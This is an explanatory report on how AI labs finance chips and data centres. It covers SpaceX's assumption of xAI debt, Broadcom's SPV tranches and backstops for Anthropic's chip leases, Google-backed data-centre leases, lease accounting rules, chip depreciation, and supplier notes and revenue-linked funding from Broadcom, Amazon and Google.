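The merger by itself did not make SpaceX responsible for xAI's debt, because a parent company normally has to repay a subsidiary's debt only if it has guaranteed it. If the AI business had failed, SpaceX could have let X and xAI default and lost only what it had invested in them, though the failure would have hurt its reputation with lenders. SpaceX gave up that option in March, when it borrowed the $20 billion in its own name.

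If the AI business had failed before the refinancing and its assets had sold for $5 billion, its lenders would have lost about $12.5 billion. If the same thing happened after the refinancing, SpaceX would still owe its own lenders the full amount and would have to cover that $12.5 billion from Starlink's profits or its cash. SpaceX's shareholders would bear the loss, and its bondholders would lose money only if the rest of the company also did very badly.

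SpaceX's shareholders save about $820 million a year in interest, but they now bear most of the risk that the old lenders were charging for. The deal may still have made everyone better off, because Starlink's earnings can support the AI business through a bad year that might otherwise have ended in an expensive bankruptcy. The shareholders may also have been partly compensated in advance, if the debt reduced the number of SpaceX shares that xAI's owners got in the merger. But Musk controlled both companies, so the two sides did not negotiate that number independently.

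Pressure from lenders on xAI has mostly disappeared, because it no longer has bondholders who could push it into default over its own results, although it still has to pay rent on its chips. Its budget now depends on SpaceX, which told investors that it could cut spending on data centres and move the money to other parts of the company. Public shareholders cannot force that choice because Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, which gives him control of shareholder votes. Shareholders who dislike his spending on AI can sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise equity.

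Lenders could regain some influence if SpaceX spends its cash quickly. Its credit line, now $5 billion, has a maintenance covenant that limits debt to 3.75 times EBITDA. The bridge loan had the same limit and let SpaceX first subtract 85% of its unrestricted cash from its debt, and SpaceX amended the credit line to match the bridge loan's terms. If that definition still applies, SpaceX easily met the limit in September 2026, because 85% of its $51.3 billion in cash exceeded its total debt.

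But SpaceX expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the last quarter of 2026. If its cash fell to $10 billion while its debt stayed at $38 billion, it would need EBITDA of about $7.9 billion to pass the test, compared with an adjusted $6.6 billion in 2025. If it failed, SpaceX could lose access to the credit line when it was short of cash, though failing would not by itself make the bonds due.

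The company also has to protect its investment-grade rating to keep borrowing at these rates. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that he was confident of keeping it. According to Outlook Business, Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management told Bloomberg that SpaceX's credit depends largely on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business can support itself before the equity runs out. If it cannot, bond investors could demand higher interest or refuse to lend, and SpaceX would have to sell more shares or spend less on AI.

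## Companies that borrow to own chips and data centres and lease them to labs

Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, 许's Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. But by August, investors had agreed to lend about $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic would use. The borrowers are special purpose vehicles (SPVs), so Anthropic must pay for what it uses but does not owe the loans.

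### How AI XPV Platform works

In June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Its first deal finances enough of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to draw more than 1 gigawatt of electricity. Broadcom helps design these chips. The partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028.

The first deal works like this:

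1. Anthropic agrees to lease racks of TPUs for five years.
2. Investors commit to lend the SPV up to $34.5 billion.
3. As each batch of racks arrives, the SPV borrows part of that sum and pays for them.
4. Anthropic uses the racks and pays rent to the SPV.
5. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and gradually repay its lenders.
6. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom covers part of any loss.

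Epoch AI expects about 16 batches, with roughly $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Lending in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment that lenders could seize. Latham (2026), the law firm that represented Apollo, describes the capital as committed, so Anthropic does not have to find new lenders for each batch if credit markets worsen.

Because the SPV's only business is leasing the racks to Anthropic, its lenders do not have to share the racks with Anthropic's other creditors. They mainly need to judge whether Anthropic will pay the rent and what the racks would be worth if it did not, rather than assess its whole business.

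If the average interest rate is 6% and the rent repays the whole debt in five equal yearly payments, Anthropic will pay about $8.2 billion a year once all the racks are running. That is more than its revenue for all of 2025. But its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, so the rent looks much more affordable now than when investors began planning the deal.

### The three tranches and Broadcom's backstop

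The lenders divided the debt as follows. Quartz (2026) credits Bloomberg with the terms of the senior tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Senior | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Junior | No |

A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do because Broadcom backstops their tranche and they are repaid first. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's backstop alone could be worth. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year, which Anthropic would otherwise have had to cover with higher rent.

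Because of the backstop, the senior tranches also received investment-grade ratings, according to TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Lenders still did not treat them quite like Broadcom's own debt, which included five-year bonds sold at 4.3% in January. The comparison is rough because market rates may have changed by June, but investors probably wanted extra interest for relying on a limited promise in an unfamiliar kind of deal.

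In its quarterly report, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, perhaps because Anthropic will have paid off some of that debt before the SPV borrows the rest.

Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call the deal a risky way for Broadcom to sell more chips. But a supplier can afford to guarantee a loan that a bank would refuse, because it also profits from the sale. Suppose Broadcom spends $5 billion to supply racks that it sells for $10 billion. If the customer defaults and Broadcom has to pay lenders $4 billion, it is still $1 billion better off than if it had sold nothing. Broadcom's chip division had a gross margin of about 70% in the quarter to May 2026, although the margin on complete racks is probably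 lower because they contain other companies' parts.

### What would happen in a default

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the SPV owes $20 billion to senior lenders and $4.5 billion to junior lenders. If the racks sell for $12 billion, the senior lenders get all of it. Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion. The table compares this with two higher sale prices, leaving out unpaid interest and the costs of the sale.

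| Racks sell for | Senior lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders receive | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $18 billion | $18 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $22 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |

Without the backstop, the senior lenders would have recovered 60 cents on the dollar in the first case.

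Broadcom could also take over Anthropic's lease and find another user for the racks. Suppose it then owed rent worth $24.5 billion, enough to repay both groups of lenders, and could charge a new user $18 billion. It would lose $6.5 billion, less than the $8 billion it would lose by selling the racks for $12 billion. The junior lenders would be repaid in full, even though Broadcom never promised them anything. How much they recover could therefore depend on which option costs Broadcom less.

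### The $63 billion transaction

On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic published its IPO filing, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for more of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. A new SPV will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

The debt is split between a first lien and a second lien, whose holders have a claim on the collateral left after first-lien holders are repaid. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, which carries a Reuters report, puts the first-lien debt at about $43.5 billion, leaving $19.5 billion for the second lien. Bankers had earlier proposed $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026).

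Blackstone's funds were set to buy $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing*. If that amount did not change, other investors still had to provide about $10.5 billion. Blackstone was the only firm named as having committed to the second lien.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior debt | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
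| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | about $19.5 billion |
| Junior share of the total | 13% | 31% |
| Yield on junior debt | 8.5% | reportedly above 10% |
| Broadcom's support | up to $29 billion | an amount equal to the senior debt |

Broadcom's promise in October is called residual value support, which means the guarantor promises that the equipment will be worth at least a set amount on a given date or after a given event. If the guarantor promised $20 billion and the chips sold for $12 billion, it would pay the $8 billion difference. The announcement does not include the conditions that would trigger Broadcom's payment, so it is unclear whether the lenders have exactly the protection they got in June.

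Together, the two deals could expose Broadcom to as much as $72.5 billion, more than its own debt of $66.7 billion in May. The peak should be lower, because Anthropic will be paying off the June deal while the later chips are still arriving. Broadcom can afford large losses, since its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in a single quarter. But Anthropic is the tenant in both deals, so one default could trigger both of Broadcom's promises. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time.

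### Anthropic's credit rating

KBRA, a smaller rival of the three main rating agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. The rating concerned the junior debt in the first Broadcom deal. Holders of that debt depend directly on Anthropic and the value of its racks for repayment.

许 reports that KBRA received figures for revenue, adjusted operating income and annualized revenue, along with a second-quarter forecast, but not free cash flow or EBITDA. Its analysts therefore had to make assumptions, and they used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, above its forecast of $10.9 billion.

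The yields on the junior debt give another estimate of the risk. Suppose junior lenders would lose everything in a default and could otherwise earn 4% on government bonds. At a yield of 8.5%, they break even if the chance of default is about 4% a year, since 0.96 × 1.085 is about 1.04. At 10%, they break even at about 5.5%. The lenders' own estimates of the risk were probably lower, because they also want to be paid for holding debt that is hard to sell.

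The yield rose even though Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly. One likely reason is that the second deal needed more than four times as much junior debt, and the funds most willing to lend to Anthropic had already bought some. Investors had also become less hopeful about Anthropic's credit rating. EconoTimes reported that Blackstone, which had previously expected a higher rating, told its investors in October that Anthropic might be rated below investment grade after its IPO. By late November, fund managers expected a rating of BB, one step below KBRA's, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

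With an investment-grade rating, Anthropic could borrow from more insurers and pension funds and would need Broadcom less.

### Data centres backed by Google

Anthropic also needs buildings with enough power to run the chips. Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres, is leasing five sites for Anthropic. At each site, a separate company borrows from investors, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack to use it. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

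| Site | Developer | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
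| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc have much more debt per megawatt than the others. They may cost more to build, or their developers may be putting in less of their own money.

Unlike racks, these buildings did not exist when investors lent the money. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund finishing the buildings, and Google's backstop for each lease takes effect only when that lease begins. If Fluidstack then stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for the backstop, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

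The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the chip deal. Epoch AI thinks lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

The initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options, while the chip leases last five. Anthropic or another user will have to find new chips, or keep using old ones, to make the building worth its rent in the second half of the initial lease. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with its chip suppliers even after it has paid for the first generation of racks.

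If Anthropic failed, Broadcom might have to deal with the racks and Google with the buildings. A buyer would pay more for racks that were already installed and connected to power, so the two companies would have good reason to cooperate. Google could also use the racks and buildings itself, since it already runs its services on TPUs.

### xAI's Valor lease and Meta's Hyperion campus

xAI leases Nvidia chips through a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. In January 2026, Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor's $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment for xAI. Nvidia was among the investors in Valor's fund.

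The loan covered about 65% of the cost, so the equipment could lose about a third of its value before a sale would leave the lenders short. At AI XPV Platform, debt covers almost the whole cost, and Broadcom's promise replaces most of that margin of safety. Nvidia's arrangement is safer for the supplier because an investor in a fund can normally lose only what it put in.

Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own AI models, used a similar structure in October 2025 for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds due in 2049.

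Meta's first lease lasts four years, with options to extend. Investors were unlikely to lend until 2049 against only four years of rent, so Meta also gave them a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference, up to a limit, which could make leaving early expensive.

### When the debt appears on a lab's balance sheet

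An obligation is "off-balance-sheet" if it does not appear as a liability in a company's accounts. Accounting rules treat a special-purpose vehicle's (SPV's) loans differently from the rent a lab owes it, so the loans can stay off the lab's balance sheet while the rent appears on it.

A company must consolidate an SPV, or add its assets and debts to the company's own accounts, if the company has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the SPV's finances and could bear losses or receive gains that are significant for the SPV. This test applies to "variable interest entities", which include most companies with too little equity to support themselves. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by capefearadvisors, describes Broadcom's vehicle as a variable interest entity.

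The consolidation test leaves room for judgement. With up to $29 billion at stake in the June deal, Broadcom could clearly bear significant losses, but it would consolidate the SPV only if it also had power over it. Broadcom describes its role as providing a backstop to an "investor partner". Meta does not consolidate the Hyperion venture, although it owns part of it, guarantees some of its value and manages the construction and the property. Those roles arguably give Meta considerable power over the venture.

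The rules for leases are stricter. When a lease of more than a year begins, US companies must record a liability equal to the value today of the fixed rent they expect to pay. If the rent is R a year for n years and the discount rate is r, the liability is

R × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

For example, rent of $2 billion a year for four years, discounted at 5%, gives a liability of about $7.1 billion. Over 20 years, the same rent gives $24.9 billion. The company counts rent for an optional extension only if it is reasonably certain to extend, and counts a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. A short lease with options and a guarantee, like Meta's, can therefore create a much smaller reported liability than a long one, even if the company expects to stay for decades.

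Accountants treat a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life as a finance lease, and many use 75% as the threshold. At that threshold, a five-year chip lease is a finance lease if the chips are expected to last less than about six years and eight months. Other long leases are usually operating leases. These also create a liability, but investors and loan contracts are less likely to count it as debt.

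A lease does not go on a lab's balance sheet until the lab can start using the equipment or building. Anthropic could therefore report no debt in June even though it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes the $321.4 billion figure from the company's prospectus. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028, so much of the rent will soon become liabilities on Anthropic's balance sheet.

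SpaceX records the Valor lease as debt and lists it separately from its finance leases, probably because of an accounting rule for companies that sell an asset and lease it back. Under that rule, the deal would not count as a sale if xAI controlled the chips before Valor bought them and the lease either covered most of their useful life or gave xAI certain rights to buy them back. xAI would instead keep the chips in its accounts and record the money from Valor as a loan. The rule would not apply to a lab that leased chips it had never controlled, even if it paid the same rent.

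### How fast chips lose value

Large companies disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Rental prices can fall faster than either estimate suggests. In June 2025, Amazon cut the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips by about 44%, less than two years after it began offering them.

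The next table shows why this matters to lenders by comparing the remaining debt with the value of the racks if they lose 30% or 50% of their value each year. It assumes that lenders advance the whole $34.5 billion at once and that rent repays it over five years at 6% interest.

| End of year | Debt left | Racks, losing 30% a year | Shortfall | Racks, losing 50% a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
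| 1 | $28.4 billion | $24.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $17.3 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $16.9 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.6 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $11.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $10.7 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $8.3 billion | none | $2.2 billion | $5.6 billion |

If the SPV repays its junior lenders last, they would absorb the first $4.5 billion of any shortfall. If the racks lose 30% of their value a year, the junior lenders would bear nearly all of the loss and Broadcom would pay at most about $500 million. If the racks lose 50% a year, Broadcom would pay almost $9 billion after a default at the end of the second year. The lenders are most exposed in the first two or three years, because the racks lose the most value then and rent pays down the debt slowly.

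Custom chips may be especially hard to sell. LongPort's *AI-Style Financial Innovation* cites Bank of America analyst Tom Curcuruto, who pointed out that the platform relied mainly on one tenant. It adds that Broadcom's custom chips lack the established second-hand market that exists for aircraft and ordinary servers. Only a few companies have the software and expertise to use large numbers of TPUs.

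On the other hand, old chips can hold their value when new ones are scarce. Anthropic said in its prospectus that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. If Anthropic failed because its customers had moved to another lab, that lab might be eager to rent the racks. Lenders therefore have less to fear from that kind of failure than from a slump in the whole industry.

### What the lenders can demand from the lab

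The loan agreement is with the SPV, so the loan covenants cannot directly limit what Anthropic does. The lenders' influence over Anthropic comes through the lease. In deals like this, the SPV usually pledges the lease to its lenders, who can collect the rent themselves if the SPV defaults.

An equipment lease typically requires the tenant to insure and maintain the equipment, allow inspections and return it if the lease ends early. Many leases also have a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the tenant to keep paying even if the equipment breaks down or the two sides are in a dispute. If the tenant defaults, the owner can usually take the equipment back and claim the remaining rent, minus what it earns from a new user.

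A lease can also include financial tests, such as a minimum amount of cash, which would give lenders influence before the lab missed a payment. It is unclear whether Anthropic's leases include such tests. The company filed a chip lease with its prospectus, but Rijo found that it had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the prices. In at least one case, the tenant is a subsidiary, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for the rent. A parent company owes its subsidiary's rent only if it has guaranteed it, as with a loan.

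US bankruptcy law also limits what owners can recover. A bankrupt tenant can choose, lease by lease, whether to keep the property and pay what it owes or give it back. If it gives up a building, the landlord's claim for future rent is capped at the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years. If Fluidstack went bankrupt with ten years left on its Lake Mariner lease, the owner could claim only about a year and a half of future rent, and might not receive all of it. This makes Google's backstop especially valuable to the lenders.

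A lab that wants to survive will probably pay its chip rent before many of its other bills, because without the chips it could not serve its customers and would have even less money. The SPV's lenders may therefore be safer than their lack of a direct claim on the lab suggests. But the lab also has less room to cut spending in a crisis, because it could delay a research project much more easily than it could return racks it had promised to rent for five years.

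Senior lenders have little reason to interfere in Anthropic's business as long as they trust Broadcom to pay. Junior lenders have more reason, but during the lease they can do little beyond what the contract allows. Broadcom could lose a large sum, and it also has something Anthropic wants, since it supplies the next generation of chips and decides whether to support the next loan. SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping two leading AI labs bridge the gap between their cash flow and their upfront investments.

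Anthropic will also need investors again. Blackstone lent in both of the Broadcom deals, and few other firms can provide billions of dollars of junior debt at once. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed investors, they could not cancel the existing leases, but they could demand a higher yield on the next deal or ask for financial tests in the new lease. Anthropic could refuse, but it might then have to pay cash for its next chips or buy fewer of them.

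## Loans from suppliers, tied to chips and revenue

Three of Anthropic's computing suppliers have also agreed to finance the company. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon provides money as it delivers computing capacity. A supplier has more ways to influence a lab than a bank does. In 2026, however, Anthropic had enough cash that it hardly needed this money.

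### Why suppliers lend to their customers

As with a backstop, a supplier can take a risk that a bank would refuse, because the supplier also profits from the sale. Suppose a chip company accepts a $1 billion note for chips that cost it $500 million to make. Ignoring interest, the company breaks even on average if the chance of repayment is 50%, while a bank that lent $1 billion in cash would break even only if repayment were certain.

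This works only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $1 billion in cash for them, accepting the note puts the full $1 billion at risk, and the supplier should be as careful as a bank. Broadcom seems to be in between. It expects revenue from AI chips of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, so it has plenty of demand. But Anthropic is expected to be its largest computing customer in 2027, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Without Anthropic, Broadcom would struggle to grow that fast. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom also had to keep up with Nvidia, which uses its own money to help customers buy its chips.

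If a lab breaks its agreement with a supplier that has lent it money, the supplier can refuse to deliver chips. This is harder to deal with than a bank refusing to lend more, because the lab can look for another bank but cannot quickly move its software to another kind of chip. Some suppliers also own shares in the lab, so they may accept risks that would worry an ordinary lender.

### How Broadcom's notes work

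The Note Purchase Agreement between Broadcom and Anthropic took effect on March 31, 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary will owe Broadcom quarterly rent for chips, which Anthropic can pay by issuing a note, a promise to pay later. As Rijo explains, Broadcom never hands over cash under the agreement, so Anthropic cannot spend the $42 billion on salaries or another company's chips.

Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion over five years for this lease, and the notes could cover about a third of that. If the rent were spread evenly, at about $6.3 billion a quarter, Anthropic could pay entirely in notes for the first 20 months. Anthropic (2026) expected the chips to come online gradually from 2027, so the rent will probably start lower and the notes could last longer.

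Broadcom has to pay its manufacturers in cash while it waits for Anthropic to pay. That may be why the agreement lets it name a financing partner. A partner with no chips to sell would care only about being repaid, and would probably be less patient with Anthropic than Broadcom would be.

Anthropic had probably not issued any notes by November 2026, since it said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell them before completing its IPO. Three terms that matter for Broadcom's influence are unconfirmed: what counts as a breach, when the notes fall due and how they convert into shares. Anthropic also blacked out several conversion prices in its agreements with suppliers.

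The conversion price could matter more than the interest. For example, if a note had grown to $1.3 billion and converted at $74 a share, the middle of the price range Anthropic proposed for its IPO, Broadcom would get about 17.6 million shares. Those shares would be worth $2.6 billion if the share price had doubled to $148 by then. If the price had fallen to $37, Broadcom would do better to ask for its $1.3 billion in cash, assuming it had that choice and Anthropic could pay.

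### What the notes cost

A note carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash. Each quarter it is added to the principal, and from then on Anthropic owes interest on that too. After t years, a note of P dollars at a yearly rate of r has grown to

P × (1 + r/4)^(4t)

For a note of $1 billion, this gives:

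| Years since issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| 2 | $1.195 billion | $1.292 billion |
| 3 | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |
| 5 | $1.561 billion | $1.896 billion |

Over three years, the higher rate costs Anthropic an extra $162 million. If it issued $2.1 billion of notes every quarter for five years at 9%, it would use up the $42 billion limit and owe about $52.3 billion at the end. This assumes that the added interest does not count towards the limit and that no notes fall due or convert before then.

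Because Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash, it cannot default by missing an interest payment, and Broadcom has fewer chances to demand something in return for waiting. But the debt keeps growing, so Anthropic would have more to repay or refinance when the notes mature.

The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% that junior lenders accepted in Broadcom's June chip deal, and far above what banks charge. If Anthropic earns 4% on its cash, paying $1 billion of rent with a note instead of cash costs it about $50 million a year. Anthropic has well over $100 billion in cash, so it has little reason to pay this way, and the notes, like its bank line, are more useful as insurance.

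### If Anthropic breaks the agreement

The name "Breach Period" suggests a time when Anthropic has broken a promise in the notes or the lease. Since there is a rate for notes issued during such a period, Broadcom presumably must keep accepting at least some of them. This is more generous than a bank credit line, which a borrower in default usually cannot draw on.

But certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once, and Anthropic could use the $42 billion facility only to a limited extent to pay it, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). If the rent were spread evenly and such a default happened after three years, up to $50 billion could fall due. Anthropic would have to pay most of that in cash or persuade Broadcom to wait.

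In April 2026 Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account as security for Broadcom, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. If those circumstances include a fall in Anthropic's credit rating, Broadcom could ask for more cash just when other lenders were becoming nervous.

### Amazon's money arrives with its chips

Amazon has been financing Anthropic for longer, and its loans have mostly turned into shares. Between 2023 and 2025 it invested $8 billion in notes that convert into non-voting preferred stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which cites Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, while an $8 billion loan at 9% interest would have earned it $180 million. Amazon therefore has much more to gain as a shareholder than as a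 lender.

The same report describes a newer credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic draws the money by issuing convertible notes to Amazon before a "liquidity event" (usually a public listing or the sale of the company) and common stock afterwards. Once Anthropic is public, drawing on the facility will therefore mean selling shares to Amazon, with no debt to repay. The facility expires 30 months after the listing.

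The table compares the suppliers' main commitments and options:

| Supplier | Amount | Form | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Convertible notes | Only for chip rent |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Convertible notes, then common stock | Amazon delivers computing capacity |
| Amazon | Up to $5 billion | Share purchase | Amazon chooses to join a future share sale |
| Google | $30 billion | Unconfirmed | Google can require Anthropic to meet revenue targets |
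| Google | Up to $10 billion | Share purchase | Google chooses to buy at the IPO price |

The amount of capacity required for each part of Amazon's money is redacted. Meeting the condition depends mostly on Amazon's own performance, so Anthropic cannot meet it by releasing a model sooner. The condition also suits Anthropic's cash needs fairly well, because if Amazon finishes a data centre six months late, both the money for it and the bills arrive late.

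Much of Amazon's investment is likely to come back to it as sales. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, about six times the $18 billion that Amazon had invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Funding that grows with deliveries gives Anthropic a reason to stay with Amazon even if another supplier offers somewhat better chips. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which limits how many shares it can get in exchange for funding.

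### Google's revenue targets

Google's agreement lets it tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted. This is the most direct known contractual link between a frontier lab's funding and its revenue.

Suppose Google has to provide $10 billion if Anthropic's revenue for the year reaches $100 billion, and Anthropic is on course for $97 billion. Anthropic might make up the missing $3 billion by releasing a model in November instead of January, or by moving chips from research to paying customers. If it were on course for $60 billion or $140 billion, the target would hardly affect those decisions.

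Even in the close case, if Google received $10 billion worth of shares for its $10 billion, Anthropic's existing shareholders would be no richer. Anthropic would only avoid having to raise the money elsewhere. If raising it elsewhere cost 2%, including fees and a lower share price, missing the target would cost Anthropic $200 million. At a 30% profit margin, the $3 billion shortfall in sales would cost it $900 million, so the lost profit would be a stronger incentive than Google's target.

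If nobody else will invest, however, Anthropic might cut spending sharply or default without Google's $10 billion, and a model release that brought in the last $3 billion of revenue needed to meet its target could decide whether the company survived. Other investors would also be most likely to refuse after a year of disappointing sales, when Anthropic had missed that target. Google's money, like a bank line with strict conditions, may therefore be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

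Anthropic was far from that situation in late 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would add about $59 billion, before fees, to the cash Anthropic already had. Its revenue was also growing quickly. Some of the targets might be easy to meet if Google and Anthropic had set them before this growth, but if they had based them on ambitious forecasts, Anthropic could grow quickly and still miss them.

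A revenue target also differs from the financial tests lenders normally use because it leaves out costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, because it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A lender worried about repayment might object to spending that much on growth, but the growth still counts toward a revenue target, and Google earns more when Anthropic rents more computing power from it.

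It is also unclear whether Google's $30 billion is debt. Google has a separate option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any such purchase would reduce a Google financing facility by the same amount. If that is the $30 billion facility, Google could replace up to a third of its conditional funding with a share purchase. Investors who buy shares can also set revenue targets, so the clause is better evidence of what a large supplier can negotiate than of how debt affects a lab.

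### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic said in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as both a hardware supplier and a financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest". It warned that these conflicts, or Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware, could affect Anthropic's access to the computing power it needs.

Prices are the simplest example. If Broadcom raised the rent on new racks by $1 billion and Anthropic paid the increase with a note, Broadcom would earn more on the chips and then charge 9% interest on the extra $1 billion. A bank would have reason to check whether its borrower was overpaying, since that makes the borrower less able to repay. Broadcom has less reason to check because it receives the overpayment.

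A dispute over faulty equipment could also be awkward, because Broadcom would be both the other party and the creditor. Anthropic might want to withhold rent until Broadcom fixed the racks, but that could count as a payment default and put its financing at risk. Broadcom would then decide whether to waive the default, with a stake in who was right that an independent lender would not have.

However, Broadcom would lose a great deal if it treated Anthropic harshly. Besides holding any notes, it has promised to cover part of the losses on the SPV debt described earlier, and it would lose its largest computing customer. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that all this financing had become a concentrated bet on the revenue of two companies. A bank with a small share of a credit line might prefer to take its money and leave, but Broadcom has good reason to give Anthropic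 more time and keep delivering chips, at least while it believes the company can recover.

Anthropic's suppliers have little power as shareholders. They mostly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. A trust of financially disinterested trustees can generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters after the IPO. A supplier that wants to change Anthropic's behaviour therefore has to rely on its contracts or on what Anthropic will need from it in the future.

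Google and Amazon also help sell Claude. Cloud marketplaces, where cloud customers buy software, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google could therefore affect whether Anthropic meets its revenue targets, for example by promoting Claude less than its own Gemini models. Google is unlikely to obstruct Anthropic deliberately, because it would lose some cloud revenue and damage its own investment. But Anthropic would have to consider Google's reaction before moving a large order to another chip supplier.

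## Partners that borrow against OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI had little debt of its own and had never drawn on its bank credit line. But its partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion from investing in OpenAI or building data centres for it, according to a Financial Times count carried in The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*. A senior OpenAI executive told the newspaper that the strategy was to leverage "other people's balance sheets".

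The partners borrow against the payments they expect from OpenAI, either in their own names or through special-purpose vehicles. OpenAI does not sign the loan agreements, but the payments it has promised are still fixed obligations.

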